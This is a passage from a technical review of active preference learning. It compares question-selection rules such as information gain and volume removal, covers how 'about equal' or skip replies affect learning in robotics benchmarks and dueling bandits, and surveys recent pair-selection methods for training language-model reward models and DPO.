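The preference for easy questions is compatible with the earlier result that a comparison carries the most Fisher information when d = 0, because that result concerns information about the gap, while the learner here is estimating the weights. Information about a weight also grows with the square of the difference in its feature, which is zero for identical options. The best pair for a learner that already has good estimates is therefore a near-tie between very different options, such as a fast movement that stays far from obstacles and a slow one that passes close to them.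 Early on, the candidates differ so much that the learner can find questions that are easy for the person whichever candidate is right, but the useful questions get harder as the candidates converge.

Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop. One sets a minimum gain for each question, in bits, and stops when no question reaches its minimum. Later replies partly repeat what earlier ones revealed, so if no single question reaches its minimum, no series of questions reaches the sum of their minimums. With a minimum of 0.2 bits, for example, the pair with g = 1 would not be shown in either format.

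### The "about equal" experiments

Bıyık and colleagues tested both selection rules on four simulated tasks: a linear system with six state variables, a car driving near another car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches among obstacles. For each task, they simulated 100 users with random weights and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction. Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal on every task, with or without the tie option. Allowing ties also reduced the number of wrong answers.

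In three of the four tasks, the "about equal" replies gave the learner useful information, so the benefit of the tie option did not come only from fewer wrong answers. When the team kept the option but made the learner ignore these replies, it learned more slowly than when it used them for the car, the tossing robot and the arm, and at almost the same speed for the linear system.

In those tests the learner knew the threshold. In another test, each simulated user had a different threshold, with log θ between 0 and 2, and the learner had to estimate it along with the weights. It still learned faster from three-way replies than from forced choices. But the simulated users followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed, and under that formula a three-way reply usually carries more information than a forced choice anyway.

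The user study compared the two rules for selecting questions, using only forced choices with no "about equal" option. Fifteen people did the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve did the task with a real Fetch arm. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. This is good evidence for asking easier questions, but we still don't know whether real people's "about equal" replies help as much as simulated ones.

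### Can uncertain decisions teach more than easy ones?

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study an observer who watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how that person weighs one kind of mistake against another. For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the chance that the patient is having one, c the loss from needless treatment and 1 − c the loss from a missed heart attack. The expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating, so the doctor should treat when q is at least c. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is a 10% chance counts a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as needless treatment.

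We can learn c only from decisions about borderline cases, because all doctors would treat the same patients if every patient's condition were certain. The number of decisions needed to find c to within ε is proportional to 1/(p_c ε), where p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. If the patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a precision of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions, or 1,000 if borderline cases are ten times rarer.

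The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor is unsure about the patient but applies a fixed c without error. Given c, the doctor's decision is certain, so the term for the person's own uncertainty in the information-gain formula is zero. This also requires the observer to know the chance q in each case. The robot's owner, by contrast, is certain about the world but can't say which of two nearly equal speeds is better.

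The main result assumes that the doctor decides optimally. Laidlaw and Russell extend it to people who consistently ignore some of the evidence, but not to people who waver at random near their threshold. Such wavering would make borderline decisions less informative. Letting the doctor refer borderline cases to a colleague might make those cases more informative, because the referrals would mark the threshold, much as abstentions marked the cut-off in the search for a maximum answer length.

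When replies near a tie are random, a learner that cannot choose its pairs may need a very large number of them. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove this with an extreme case in which every question concerns the same nearly tied pair. For a permitted error rate of 0.1, they use a pair on which people are right only 50.0045% of the time. Identifying the better option by two standard errors would then take almost 500 million replies. A learner that can choose its pairs avoids this problem and estimates the utility function's weights efficiently, even from noisy replies.

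Part of this difficulty comes from how Ge and colleagues define success. Their learner must name the better option in every pair, however small the difference, whereas Zhu and Nowak's classifier may abstain when the difference is small.

### Simulated teachers who tie or skip

Robotics researchers often test selection methods on simulated teachers, programs that compare two clips of behaviour using the true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark in which some of these teachers can decline to choose. The "Equal" teacher reports a tie if the clips' total rewards differ by less than a set amount, and the learner counts the tie as half a preference for each clip. The "Skip" teacher gives no label if both clips earn less than a set amount.

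Lee and colleagues describe a skip as marking the clips as incomparable, but their rule skips a pair based only on whether both clips are poor, so it can discard a pair in which one clip is much better than the other. This makes a skip closer to Arena's "both are bad" than to "cannot tell". *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, uses the same two rules for its teachers.

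On Quadruped, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, agents did better with the Equal or Skip teacher than with one who always named the clip with the higher reward. The teacher who always chose did worse because it is completely consistent even about trivial differences, which inflates the learned gaps. Ties keep these gaps from growing too large, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations, and skips remove some of the comparisons that inflate them.

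Lee and colleagues also varied how the learner chose its 2,000 questions on Quadruped. Choosing the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain produced more ties than choosing at random but led to higher returns, so the extra ties did not mean that questions were wasted. One version of this method picks pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50, which in principle has the same weakness as volume removal. This weakness probably did little harm here, because the learner chose from a random batch of recorded clips that would seldom include two identical ones.

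*Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) treats equal preferences as a separate training task, which the reward model learns together with ordinary preferences. All these simulated teachers report a tie when the true rewards of two clips differ by less than an exact threshold. People's thresholds are noisy, so their ties are less reliable evidence that two clips are close.

### Finding the best option when ties are allowed

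A developer who only needs the best of several options, such as ten system prompts, faces a dueling bandit problem. An algorithm repeatedly picks two options, sees which one a person prefers, and tries to find the best in as few comparisons as possible. Most research on this problem allows only two replies. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) adds a third reply for indifference.

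Their winner is the option with the highest Copeland score. An option gets one point for each rival it beats, meaning that a win is the most likely reply, and half a point for each rival with which indifference is the most likely reply. Let Δ be the smallest lead, over all pairs, of the most likely reply over the second most likely. To be wrong with probability at most δ, any algorithm may need a number of comparisons of the order of

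(n²/Δ²) log(1/δ)

for n options. The algorithm that Bengs and colleagues propose, POCOWISTA, comes close to this limit. If the preferences are also transitive in a suitable sense, a modified version reduces the n² to roughly n log n. With 100 options, that is the difference between checking all 4,950 pairs and checking several hundred.

Letting people answer "about equal" changes which pairs are hard to learn. If people must choose between two equally good options, Δ, the difference in probability between the two most likely replies, is 0, and no number of comparisons can settle which option wins. In the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, these options tie 50% of the time and each win 25%, so Δ is 0.25 and relatively few comparisons are needed to identify a tie as the most likely reply. The hard pairs are those for which a win and a tie are about equally likely. When the options' log-strengths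 differ by 0.8, ties make up 44.4% of replies and wins by the stronger option 42.6%, which makes 1/Δ² almost 200 times as large as for equal options.

The Copeland score also leaves out differences that people notice less than half the time. Suppose three answers have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. With θ = 3, a tie is the most likely reply for every pair, so all three have the same Copeland score and the algorithm may return the worst. A developer who cares about such differences should fit a tie model to the replies and choose the answer with the highest estimated score.

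### Selecting comparisons for language models

Active selection, or choosing which pairs to label, was used in robotics before it was applied to language models (*CoAct*, 2026). Recent methods differ in which pairs they choose. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* favours near-ties, on the grounds that more data are needed only where it is still unclear which answer is better. If the estimated quality gap is between 1 and 3 for one pair and between −0.2 and 0.4 for another, by this reasoning the learner should query the second pair, because either answer in it could be better, even though the first estimate is less precise.

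The theory assumes that no gap is exactly zero. The number of labels needed to determine the sign of a gap grows as one over the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many as a gap of 1. The method is reported to be more efficient than earlier ones on real preference data, but it allows only two answers. If people could also answer "about equal", the pairs it prioritizes would be the ones that tie most often.

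In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, selected two of the answers for an AI judge to label, and trained on the results. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and human preference.

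| Pair selected for each prompt | Model trained with DPO | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large against small model, without labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DPO did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected for large gaps than on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original UltraFeedback data, so selection reduced the amount of data they needed by much less.

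The last row suggests why the two kinds of training differ. Its method uses no labels and relies on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better, yet it gave the best DPO result and the worst reward model. DPO seems to benefit mainly from a good answer paired with a clearly worse one, and the judge's verdict on such a pair is usually predictable. A reward model also has to learn finer distinctions, and labels matter more for those. Even so, choosing pairs purely by uncertainty did not significantly improve reward models over random choice, because the difference was below 2 points on RewardBench 2, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise.

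Large gaps may be harder to find when all the answers come from one model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons between their own answers. They selected prompts on which the model was uncertain and then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. This gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. In one setting, though, the weakest model, Gemma-2B, lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks with random pairs because some runs collapsed, while its score didn't change with the selected pairs. They tested only one selection method, so other methods could still beat random selection.

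The largest reported reduction in the number of choices needed comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on fewer than 20,000 choices and matched the result of ordinary training on 200,000. They put the reductions in earlier work at a factor of two to five, and extrapolate that their own would reach a factor of 1,000 at one million choices.

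Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The method also updates the language model after every batch, so that the comparisons use its latest answers, and changes the training rule to keep training stable. The choices came from a larger reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Human labellers would follow it less closely, and some would want to call a pair equal.

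None of these four language-model methods offers a tie or a skip, so their efficiency gains don't show what either reply would add. Robotics research has not consistently adopted ties either. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses information gain because volume removal fails in some cases, but goes back to offering only two replies. Its method selects a batch of dissimilar questions at once, so several people can answer in parallel.

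Adding the third reply to such a method would take little extra computation if the threshold is known, because the information-gain formula sums over three replies instead of two. Estimating each labeller's threshold at the same time takes more. To reduce this computation, Bıyık and colleagues suggest an approximation that treats the threshold as one more parameter to learn, although some questions then measure the threshold instead of the labeller's preferences.
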